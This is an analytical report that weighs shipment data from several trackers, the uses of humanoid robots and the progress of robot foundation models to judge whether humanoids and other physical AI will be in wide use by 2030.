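# Will robots and other physical AI be in wide use by 2030?

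## What would count as wide use by 2030?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. The field is so new that companies have not settled on a name for it. VerWey's *Physical AI* (2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that many use "embodied AI" for the same thing, although that term usually means a system with its own body. *Physical AI Matters More Than Humanoid Robots* (2026), from the analyst firm Forrester, divides physical AI into four abilities: modelling the world (for instance, predicting how a dropped object will fall), perceiving it through sensors, reasoning about how to reach a goal, and acting.

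A robot doesn't have to contain any AI. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical object that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects on them. Early robot vacuums and surgical robots that a surgeon steers by hand both fit that definition. The current excitement comes from the fact that developers have begun to control robots with large neural networks related to the ones behind chatbots. They hope that one machine could then do many jobs.

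### The machines and how they work

The oldest common type is the robot arm, a jointed arm on a fixed base that factories have used for decades to move and assemble parts. A mobile manipulator is an arm on a wheeled platform that can travel to the work. A quadruped walks on four legs, and buyers mostly want it for inspection and security. Driverless vehicles carry people or goods without a human at the wheel, and drones fly. A humanoid is a general-purpose robot with two arms and a roughly human shape. People built their stairs, shelves and tools to suit human bodies, so a humanoid should need fewer changes to its surroundings than other robots.

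Published counts depend on which machines they include. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade association behind the most widely used robot statistics, leaves out drones and driverless cars, which the Stanford Emerging Technology Review includes. The IFR also doesn't require a humanoid to have legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Unitree, a Chinese maker of two-legged robots, has complained for months that its rival Agibot counts wheeled models together with walking ones, according to the Spanish-language article *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The dispute affects which company can claim to lead the market, but it matters much less for judging wide use by 2030. Warehouse operators who need boxes moved will rarely care whether a robot has legs or wheels, so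 a sensible count includes both.

All these machines repeat the same loop many times a second. Sensors such as cameras and force gauges measure the surroundings and the positions of the robot's own joints. A controller, made up of one or more computers, works out the next movement, and actuators carry it out. Each actuator moves one joint and contains a motor, sensors and a screw or a gearbox. Electric motors spin fast but weakly, so most joints need a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns this rotation into slow, strong movement. An industrial arm has six or seven motors and runs on mains power. A humanoid, on VerWey's figures, needs a battery and 20 to 30 or more motors, so building a million humanoids takes tens of millions of actuators.

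For most of the history of robotics, engineers programmed the controller for one task at a time. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that replaces much of that work. Developers train it on varied data to control robots across many tasks. The network receives camera images and an instruction ("put the cups in the sink") and produces movements. Its training data consists of episodes, each a full record of what a robot saw, what it did and what happened during one task. Developers typically collect the data for humanoids by teleoperation, with a person controlling the robot remotely.

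Robot training data is harder to collect than text. Text was already on the internet, but somebody has to record or simulate each robot episode, and simulations often miss the untidiness of real places. The largest collections hold about a million episodes, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, whereas language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The two counts aren't directly comparable, because an episode contains far more than a token does.

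### Capacity, shipments, installed base and work done

People who describe how widespread robots are may have any of four quantities in mind:

- Production capacity is the number of robots a factory could make in a year at its planned rate.
- Shipments are the robots delivered to buyers in a period, whatever the buyers do with them.
- The installed base is the number of robots in existence and in use at a given date, or past shipments minus retirements.
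- The share of physical work done compares the useful work of robots with all the physical work that people and robots do.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. A company opens a plant and announces a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. New production lines start slowly, so the plant builds 3,000 in its first year, and the company delivers 2,500 of them. Theme parks, laboratories and trade-fair exhibitors take 1,500. The other 1,000 go to factories and warehouses, where 200 soon break down or end up in a storeroom. The remaining 800 each run for six hours a day at half a person's pace, so each does three hours of human work. Together they do 2,400 hours of human work a day, as much as 300 people on eight-hour shifts, and the announced capacity of 10,000 is about 33 times that number of people.

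Real gaps between announcements and results can be as wide. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the RoboFab plant of the American firm Agility Robotics makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, against a stated target of 10,000. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would put a million robots into its factories by 2014, but according to VerWey it had installed 40,000 by 2016. Manufacturing and logistics together took less than 18% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*. A factor of 33 won't fit every announcement about 2030, though, because a production line that works as intended climbs towards its planned rate, and buyers' uses can shift from display to labour. The example is a reason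 to check which quantity a figure measures, and for which year.

Shipments also differ from growth in the installed base because machines wear out. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the number in operation rose by 9% to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is an increase of only about 410,000, so close to 200,000 older robots must have left the count during the year. Newer kinds of robot may not last as long. The investors' magazine Colossus argues that "getting robots into the world is easier than keeping them there", and that only factory arms and robot vacuums have found a broad commercial market.

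Production forecasts can also mislead when output is growing fast, because forecasters often give the annual rate for the last month of a period. If the world's factories reached a rate of 3 million humanoids a year in December 2030, after output had doubled every six months, they would have built only about 2.2 million in all.

### Three thresholds

The most practical measure of "wide use" is the installed base of humanoids at the end of 2030. It is a closer measure of useful work than shipments are, and we can estimate it from published counts, which is hard to do for hours worked. Counting every kind of robot would make the test too easy to pass, because Denain and Rivière estimate that about 33 million wheeled robots were produced in 2025, and most of those were vacuum cleaners.

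For a sense of scale, about 3.6 billion people worldwide have jobs. *Employment and Social Trends 2026*, a report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), projects that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labour force, will be out of work in 2026 (UN News, 2026), which implies a total labour force of about 3.8 billion.

| Level | Humanoids in existence at the end of 2030 | As a share of the world's employed people | Workers per humanoid |
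|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | about 1 million or fewer | 0.03% or less | 3,600 or more |
| Noticeable | several million, common in some industries | 0.14% at 5 million | 720 at 5 million |
| Transformative | 100 million or more | 2.8% or more | 36 or fewer |

Existing robots help show what these levels would feel like. Amazon alone reports a million robots in operation in its warehouses, and the world could have that many humanoids while they still counted as "scarce". The 5 million industrial robots now at work are a fair model for "noticeable". They are few relative to the world's workforce, and people outside factories rarely see one, but South Korea has a thousand for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and any visitor to a Korean car plant would notice them. A total of 20 or 50 million humanoids would be at the upper end of "noticeable" and would already be changing wages and hiring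 in the industries that took most of them.

The shares in the table count each robot as one worker, but a robot may work many more or many fewer hours a week than a person. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* bases its cost estimates on robots that work around the clock. A robot that did so at human pace would work 168 hours a week, the equivalent of more than four full-time jobs, and 100 million of them would match about 12% of the people now employed. At the output of the robots in the invented example, the same 100 million would match about 1%. A hundred million robots would therefore count as "transformative" only if they spent most of their time on useful work.

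The number of humanoids in use may also be the wrong measure. Forrester considers the fascination with humanoids a distraction because most other forms of physical automation are cheaper, sturdier and more useful. If Forrester is right, physical AI could be in wide use by 2030 even if humanoids are still rare.

### The dispute

Those who expect robots to remain scarce argue that raising capital, testing and production take years, however good the software is. VerWey stresses that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than algorithms, and that large-scale manufacturing needs patient investors. Each robot company also buys a different set of parts, which keeps suppliers from producing any one part in bulk. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* reports Nate Evans's claim that new capacity for actuators takes "years, not quarters", but notes that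 he works for a components supplier and so has an interest in raising the concern. Testing may be even harder to speed up. Google's driverless-car project, now Waymo, began trials on public streets in 2010 and took more than ten years to offer a fully driverless ride in a city. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Chip Sales Won't Rival GenAI Anytime Soon* cites this history in arguing that humanoids are probably a decade or more away. The comparison is quite relevant to robots in homes and shops, but less so to robots in fenced-off parts of warehouses, which endanger fewer people than cars do.

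Others think that software is holding robots back, and that better AI would both raise demand and speed up the engineering. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy Lee, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are of little use today because of their "brains" more than their bodies. If so, one advance in software could make every existing robot more valuable at once, which would attract investment. Todd argues that car makers could then convert their plants, as they did to build tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and that AI could help manage the construction of new factories while finished robots worked on the sites day and night. The research organisation Forethought calls the far end of this process, in which AI and robots build ever more robots and factories, an industrial explosion. Todd guesses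 that very advanced AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones. Without converted car plants, he says, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

### Why the end of 2030 is close

Humanoids are still well within the "scarce" level in late 2026. The tracking firm Counterpoint Research counted just over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of the year, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Ignoring retirements, if shipments reached 50,000 for the year and then doubled annually, the next four years would add 1.5 million humanoids, slightly beyond the "scarce" level. If they tripled annually instead, the total would be about 6 million, which is "noticeable". Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, so reaching that total would require four more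 years of growth at the same rate. Denain and Rivière warn against counting on that, since fast growth is much easier from a tiny base and most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

The "transformative" level of 100 million humanoids would be far harder to reach. Annual shipments would have to multiply by nearly 6.5 every year, reaching about 84 million in 2030 alone, which is close to Todd's figure of about 90 million for the world's annual car production. The fastest wartime expansion that Denain and Rivière list, American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, multiplied annual output by only about 4.7 a year. In Todd's optimistic case, converted car plants raise production to a billion robots a year, but this takes up to five years from when robots can do the work, and he says they can't yet.

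That last condition makes the date tight. Much of the lead time, from deciding to add capacity to getting output from it, starts only when investors believe the robots are worth making in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. A breakthrough in early 2027 would leave time for several rounds of building. If it came at the end of 2028, a new Western plant started immediately would open around the end of 2030, with almost no robots delivered by then.

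## How many humanoids are being made, and what are they used for?

Manufacturers shipped about as many humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts the 2025 total at about 16,000. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to IT Home (2026), bringing the total for the first nine months to over 38,000.

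The research firm IDC put 2025 shipments at about 18,000, up 508% from 2024, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. That implies about 3,000 in 2024. Adding those to Counterpoint's figures gives a rough total of 57,000 humanoids shipped by the end of September 2026. Even if all of them still worked, they would be less than 6% of the one million that marks the upper limit of the "scarce" level.

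### Why the trackers disagree

Other firms have different totals for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 humanoids, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). IDC credits the Shanghai company Agibot with 8,600 robots and 35% of the market, so IDC's total must be about 24,600.

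| Tracker | World total, first half of 2026 | Agibot | Unitree | All other makers (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,500 |
| IDC | about 24,600 | 8,600 | 5,000 | about 11,000 |

IDC has the highest total, even though it counts fewer robots from the two leading makers combined than the other trackers do, because it counts about twice as many from smaller makers. China alone has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Global Times (2026), and a tracker has to find out what each one delivered and decide which models qualify. IDC noted that small, cheap humanoids for children's education and companionship have begun to sell online, according to IT Home's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026). Some of these models are close to toys, and a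 tracker that leaves them out will report a lower total.

Humanoid counts also depend on whether they include wheeled models. Counterpoint includes Agibot's wheeled G series, according to Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado en lo que va* (2026). IDC must also include some designs without legs, because two-legged models earned only 66.3% of the humanoid revenue it recorded for 2025, according to IT Brief Australia. A count of walking robots alone would be lower and might put Unitree first. But the inclusion of wheeled models wouldn't explain much of the gap between IDC and Counterpoint, since both firms count them.

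The strictest count, from the International Federation of Robotics, is only about 7,000 humanoid sales in 2025. The federation counts robots for industrial and professional service use and leaves out consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times. Trackers can also define a shipment differently. The bank Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers and excludes prototypes, trials before an order and robots that a maker keeps for itself, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

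Some totals are far higher. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan reported sales of 36,000 humanoids for $540 million in the first half of 2026, according to World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026). That averages $15,000 per robot, half the average price in IDC's figures, so Frost & Sullivan probably counts many small machines that IDC leaves out. A Chinese industry forum put shipments by Chinese makers alone at more than 40,000, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026).

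The makers' own announcements may also influence the counts. In January 2026, the research firm Omdia counted 4,200 Unitree humanoids for 2025 (TechNode, 2026). Unitree then announced that it had shipped more than 5,500 (CGTN, 2026), and by June, Fortune (2026) was citing an Omdia figure above 5,000.

These disagreements matter less for 2030 than they seem to. The highest count is about twice the lowest, but shipments have recently been doubling in well under a year, so choosing the wrong tracker would throw a projection off by several months.

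### Makers and buyers

Nearly all humanoids now come from China. Chinese companies made 95% of the robots in IDC's count for the first half of 2026 and more than 97% in Smart Analytics Global's. Fortune cites the bank Barclays' estimate of around 85% for 2025. American makers have attracted a lot of investment but shipped few robots. IT Brief Australia reports that Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each delivered only tens of units in 2025, while Tesla was still testing its humanoid internally.

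Chinese buyers also take most of the shipments, about 78% according to IDC and more than 85% according to Smart Analytics Global. Exports to the United States may become harder. According to TechRepublic, recent American rules generally deny new foreign-made robots the authorisation they need for import or sale, but don't affect models that already had it.

Agibot and Unitree together had about three-quarters of the market in the first half of the year, but only 55% in the third quarter. Agibot shipped about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, slightly fewer than its quarterly average in the first half. The share held by UBTech, a Shenzhen company, rose from 4.4% to 19.8%, as its shipments grew from an average of about 500 robots a quarter to nearly 3,200. This growth made up more than half of the worldwide increase. IT Home attributes UBTech's rise partly to a new line of lifelike robots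 for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions, so a single successful product can still noticeably change the world total.

The customers include universities, schools, theme parks, shops and companies that rent out robots for shows. More than 300 Agibot robots worked regularly at a Chimelong theme park in southern China from late September, performing and leading educational tours, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Chimelong's parks should have about 1,000 by the end of the year, which would be about 2% of all the humanoids shipped in 2026.

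Some of the demand for humanoids is government-funded. IDC lists government data-collection centres, where robots record training data, as an important destination for them. Chinese policy also supports the makers. Fortune links this support to the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which prioritises advances in humanoids.

### What the robots do

Counterpoint breaks down shipments in the first half of 2026 by use, and Xataka gives the exact shares. The unit figures below are those shares multiplied by a total of 22,000.

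| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

More than 60% of the robots went to shows, laboratories and data collection, and about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes Linda Sui, the founder of Smart Analytics Global, who seems to contradict this. She said that "industrial and commercial applications" accounted for more than 70% of shipments in the same six months, up from about 50% a year earlier.

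The two firms' figures probably differ mostly because of what counts as "commercial". Theme parks are commercial customers, and so are companies that rent out dancing robots for shop openings. Every use in Counterpoint's breakdown except data production and research adds up to 70.3%, so the two firms could be describing nearly the same market. TechRepublic's account gives some reason to doubt this, because it groups performance with research and education, separate from Agibot's industrial and commercial customers. If Smart Analytics Global also excludes performance from commercial use, the firms disagree about how roughly a third of all humanoids are used.

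In that case Counterpoint's version is more credible, because IDC got a similar result with its own categories. IDC found that research and education, performances and government data centres took 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. Retail, tourism, transport, manufacturing and private buyers took the other 31%. On either reading, Smart Analytics Global's 70% does not measure the share of humanoids doing industrial work.

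Even the 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses were mostly being tested. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint said deployments in manufacturing and logistics were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, according to IT Home. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". Some deployments are more advanced. At a Longcheer electronics factory in Nanchang, Agibot's G2 robots check the audio and interfaces of tablets at the pace of the production line, according to Gasgoo. Galbot's robots in Chinese pharmacies have moved from a pilot to daily operation.

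Industrial use accounts for a larger share of humanoid revenue than of units shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts manufacturing at 17% of 2025 revenue and logistics at 6%, a combined 23%. In the first half of 2026, the two made up less than 18% of units, even after their share of shipments had risen. This is probably because factories buy larger, more expensive models, while many performers and laboratories buy small ones.

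Humanoids are moving into industrial work, but most still go elsewhere. When Counterpoint published its total for 2025, it expected logistics, manufacturing and car making to take 72% of installations in 2027, about four times the share that factories and warehouses had in the first half of 2026. In August 2026 it was more cautious, forecasting only that service and industrial uses would overtake entertainment, data production and research over the next five years.

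### The six-month doubling time

Denain and Rivière estimate from the trend between 2022 and 2025 that humanoid production doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. Shipments in the first half of 2026 fit this estimate well. They were nearly 4 times those of a year earlier according to Counterpoint, 3.7 times according to Smart Analytics Global and 5.3 times according to IDC.

Growth slowed in the third quarter. If shipments had kept doubling every six months from Counterpoint's total for the first half, manufacturers would have delivered about 18,000 robots between July and September. They delivered just over 16,000, which corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, because a few large orders can arrive early or late. Even if the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the total for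 2025. In one of their scenarios, Denain and Rivière assume a similar slowdown, with the doubling time lengthening to about nine months by the end of 2027.

They call the current trend anomalous because of its tiny base and who is buying, but it still shows that Chinese manufacturers can more than triple their output in a year, which would matter if demand for working robots appears. According to IDC, the average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, although part of that fall may come from a shift towards smaller models. The robots in data-collection centres could also help to make later ones more capable.

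The growth is much weaker evidence of how many humanoids employers will want in 2030. A warehouse operator buys more robots if the first ones save money, but a university needs only a few for research, and a robot that draws shoppers because it is new will draw fewer once every shop has one. Jiang Han, an analyst at the Chinese consultancy Pangoal, says in an article from the World Internet Conference (2026) that many of the large deliveries companies announce go to universities and research institutes for work on algorithms, and that these robots are never used for production. Government demand could last longer because the current five-year plan runs to 2030, but it depends on officials continuing to fund it.

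Some of these markets may already be levelling off. Frost & Sullivan found that entertainment and data collection were roughly stable and research and education slightly smaller, while revenue from production work grew fastest. But the firm may have been describing market shares, in which case the number of robots in each market could still be rising.

Sustained growth would depend heavily on buyers in service, manufacturing and logistics. If shipments reach 50,000 in 2026 and then triple every year, they will be about 4 million in 2030. If demand for shows, research and data collection levels off at 100,000 robots a year, more than three times its present size, the other 3.9 million would have to go to service, manufacturing and logistics. Those uses will take about 18,000 robots in 2026 if their shares stay the same, so their shipments would have to grow about 3.8-fold every year, even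 though many of today's buyers are still deciding whether the robots are worth having. Counterpoint expects clearer growth among logistics companies, electronics manufacturers and carmakers in the first half of 2027. Repeat orders from them would be better evidence about demand in 2030 than another year of tripled sales to theme parks and laboratories.

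## Can today's robots do enough useful work?

Factories, warehouses and shops will place large repeat orders for humanoids only if the robots get enough work done. Without those orders, a robot maker has no reason to open a second plant, and its suppliers have no reason to expand. So the robots' usefulness limits how many companies will build, however quickly production could grow.

Some manufacturers are buying humanoid robots that are still much less productive than people. After delivering 500 humanoids in 2025, UBTech put the productivity of its Walker S2 at only 30% to 50% of a human worker's, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The company was aiming for 80% by 2027. Orders still grew, which UBTech's Michael Tam linked to rivalry between manufacturers. If Tesla puts humanoids on its production lines, he said, a competitor such as BYD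 may worry about falling behind. That worry can lead manufacturers to buy a few thousand robots for trials, but probably not millions.

A slow robot can still be useful. If it works at 40% of human pace for 20 hours a day, it does as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. Mistakes are harder to make up for than slowness, because someone has to notice and fix them.

### How developers train a robot foundation model

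The American company Physical Intelligence has described its model π0.7 in unusual detail (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). Its researchers started from a vision-language model, a network that had already learned from images and text what a fridge looks like and what "open the fridge" means. They then added a smaller network, the "action expert", to produce movements. Together the two networks have about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

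Much of the training consists of imitating recorded episodes in which a person controls a robot remotely. The recordings include camera images, joint positions and the operator's commands. The model receives the images and an instruction and predicts the commands that came next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to bring each prediction closer to the operator's actual commands. With enough varied examples, the model can produce sensible commands for scenes that differ from all the recordings.

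Video of people doing chores is much cheaper to collect, but it contains no motor commands. Ai and colleagues use it partly to train a second model, which takes the current camera view and an instruction and generates an image of how the scene should look a little later. π0.7 then computes movements that would produce that scene.

Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk and balance, because a simulated fall damages no hardware and a computer can run many trials at once. Figure trained the balance controller for its humanoids in more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. The company randomly varied the simulated conditions so that the controller would also work on real robots.

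In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task by itself, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence had used this method to produce specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Ai and colleagues included recordings of the specialists' attempts in the training data for π0.7, a single model. It performed about as well as the specialists, and was faster at folding varied laundry and building boxes.

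A model trained on recordings of clumsy or failed attempts would normally pick up bad habits, so Ai and colleagues label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the robot, they request top quality, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the training examples. In a laundry-folding experiment, models trained without these labels could get worse as the team added lower-quality data, while models trained with them kept improving. Labelling reduces the cost of robot data because developers no longer have to discard bad attempts.

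π0.7 outputs its movements in short batches. Each batch contains 50 commands, which specify where the joints or the gripper should go next. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a batch covers one second of movement. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a smooth path. The robot follows only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new batch based on fresh camera images, so it can correct itself two or three times a second. Figure divides the work differently. One network interprets the scene and the instruction at a slower pace, and another issues movements 200 times a second, according to Figure's *Helix*.

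### Unfamiliar homes

Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and published the results in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the humanoid had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold towels or make a bed. It had up to a minute per toy and three minutes per towel. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the chore or if a person stepped in for safety. The robot had learned the three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it.

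Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A model with the same training on the three chores, but without the earlier training on video of people, succeeded only 9% of the time. Both results come from Figure itself, and no independent researchers have reviewed them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

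A robot that completes a long chore 56% of the time can still do each step quite well. If the robot's success rate at tidying the toys matched its 56% average, and the risk of failure was the same for each toy, it handled about 96% of them correctly. Raising that to 99.5% would lift success on the whole chore to about 93%. Fairly small gains in reliability could therefore make home robots much more useful, although the last few percentage points may be the hardest to get.

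Speed is a separate problem. In one of Figure's demonstrations, folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Most people would finish in about a minute.

Other groups report similar success rates on unfamiliar work. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a new type of robot. They admit that their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are new. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. It reports a 57.4% success rate on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, which is 10.8 percentage points above the previous best.

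New tasks are becoming quicker to teach. Ai and colleagues had a person talk π0.7 through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, one step at a time. They then trained a higher-level model on those spoken instructions, and it could guide the robot about as well as the person had. The Californian company Generalist AI reports in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that its GEN-1.5 model succeeded 83% of the time after training on five minutes of data for each of several short tasks, and 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds.

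### Fixed jobs in factories

A factory can avoid much of this difficulty by training a robot for one task and having it do that task all day. Generalist's earlier GEN-1 model had an average success rate of 99% on tasks where previous models had reached 64%, according to The Robot Report. The company says each result took only an hour of robot data and that the model worked about three times as fast as its predecessors. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model fell short of 99% on some complex tasks, particularly at a useful speed.

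Chinese companies describe comparable results on production lines. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that one robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer. Another tapped a hole in a seat-belt part in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. At that speed, it would finish about 40% more parts an hour. Robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu separated pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, but only for one product category and one type of cloth. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, said humanoids could do individual steps well but couldn't yet run a whole production process without people.

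These companies chose which trials to publicise. Conventional machines have tapped holes for decades, but a robot foundation model is worth more in a factory that changes products often, because collecting an hour of new data may cost less than designing a new machine.

BMW has a longer record from a trial at its South Carolina plant, where a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours during 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That is about one part every 50 seconds. If the robot had failed at 1% of them, someone would have had to fix a problem about every 83 minutes. Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at BMW, said the humanoids on trial at the plant are "still slower than humans", according to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*.

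Factories and warehouses could therefore start buying robots in large numbers well before homes do. They could reach the "noticeable" level of several million humanoids using robots that each do a few tasks reliably, but the "transformative" level would probably require robots that can handle unfamiliar work.

### The data gap

Robots have far less training data than language models had. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the gap at 100,000 years in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). That is about how long a person would need to read the text used to train large models (van der Hoeven, *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*). Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of robot movements come to about 11 years, so on this measure even that large collection is some 9,000 times too small.

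The estimate gives a sense of scale, but we can't use it to predict when robots will be good enough. Language models needed their data to write about almost anything, while a warehouse robot needs a much narrower range of skills. An hour of reading also isn't equivalent to an hour of movement, which includes a continuous stream of images and joint positions.

Simulation could produce unlimited data, and it already works well for balance. It is less reliable for handling objects, because small errors in simulating friction or how cloth bends can make a movement fail on a real robot.

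Training robots on video of people is the most ambitious way to close the gap. Figure pays people to film their daily activities for a dataset called Index, and they upload 4.9 years of human work every day, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years would take about 56 years. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would cut the time to about seven months. The video doesn't record how hard anyone pressed or pulled, but training on it raised Helix 2.5's success from 9% to 56%. Since Figure kept everything else the same, this is strong evidence that robots can learn from human video, provided that outsiders can reproduce it. Physical Intelligence found that human video became more useful to its models as their robot data grew more varied, so video may supplement robot data rather than replace it.

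Goldberg favours collecting data from robots that already do paid work. *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for companies to buy, so that the data from their work can improve later models. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach because he is chief scientist of two robotics companies, Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics. A fleet of 100,000 robots recording day and night would collect 100,000 years of data in a year. Manufacturers had shipped only about 57,000 humanoids by September 2026, but other kinds of robot can collect data too.

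But the fleet would have to work in many different places. Fanqi Lin and colleagues ran a study with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials, which The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* summarises. Robots improved steadily as the researchers added new environments and objects, but more demonstrations in the same setting eventually helped little. Similarly, π0.7 did much worse at new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data than when they removed a random fifth. A thousand robots lifting identical boxes would therefore do far less to close the gap than you would expect from their recorded hours.

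Developers are optimistic partly because they have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the amount of training data and performance. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that models with more earlier training data succeeded more often on real robots, even though every model then received the same 5.6 hours of data for the task. Lin and colleagues found that improvement roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the variety of training data cuts errors by the same proportion.

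The timetable depends on how large that proportion is. Suppose a robot fails 44% of the time, as Helix 2.5 did, and needs to get that down to 1%. If every doubling of variety halved its errors, it would need 44 times as much variety. If halving them took a tenfold increase, it would need nearly 300,000 times as much. A scaling law is good news for robot developers, but it doesn't by itself imply that robots will be reliable by 2030.

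### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. In September 2025 he called the idea that humanoids would match human manual skill within decades "pure fantasy thinking". In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that humanoids make economic sense only if they can take over the jobs people do by hand. Researchers have worked on robot manipulation for more than 65 years, yet the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

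People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Briefly's digest of a Fortune article on Brooks. Video contains no touch data, and operators who control a robot remotely feel little or nothing of what it touches. Brooks points out that learning from large datasets worked for speech only after engineers had worked out which parts of the sound signal matter. Researchers have no similar tradition of recording and processing touch, so he doubts that more video will make up for the missing touch data.

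Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots taught by remote operation are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres and says operators can do little with robot fingers beyond opening and closing them. Towels and T-shirts suit such robots because a camera can show whether the grasp worked and a small error does no harm. Figure's towel-folding results therefore do little to refute Brooks.

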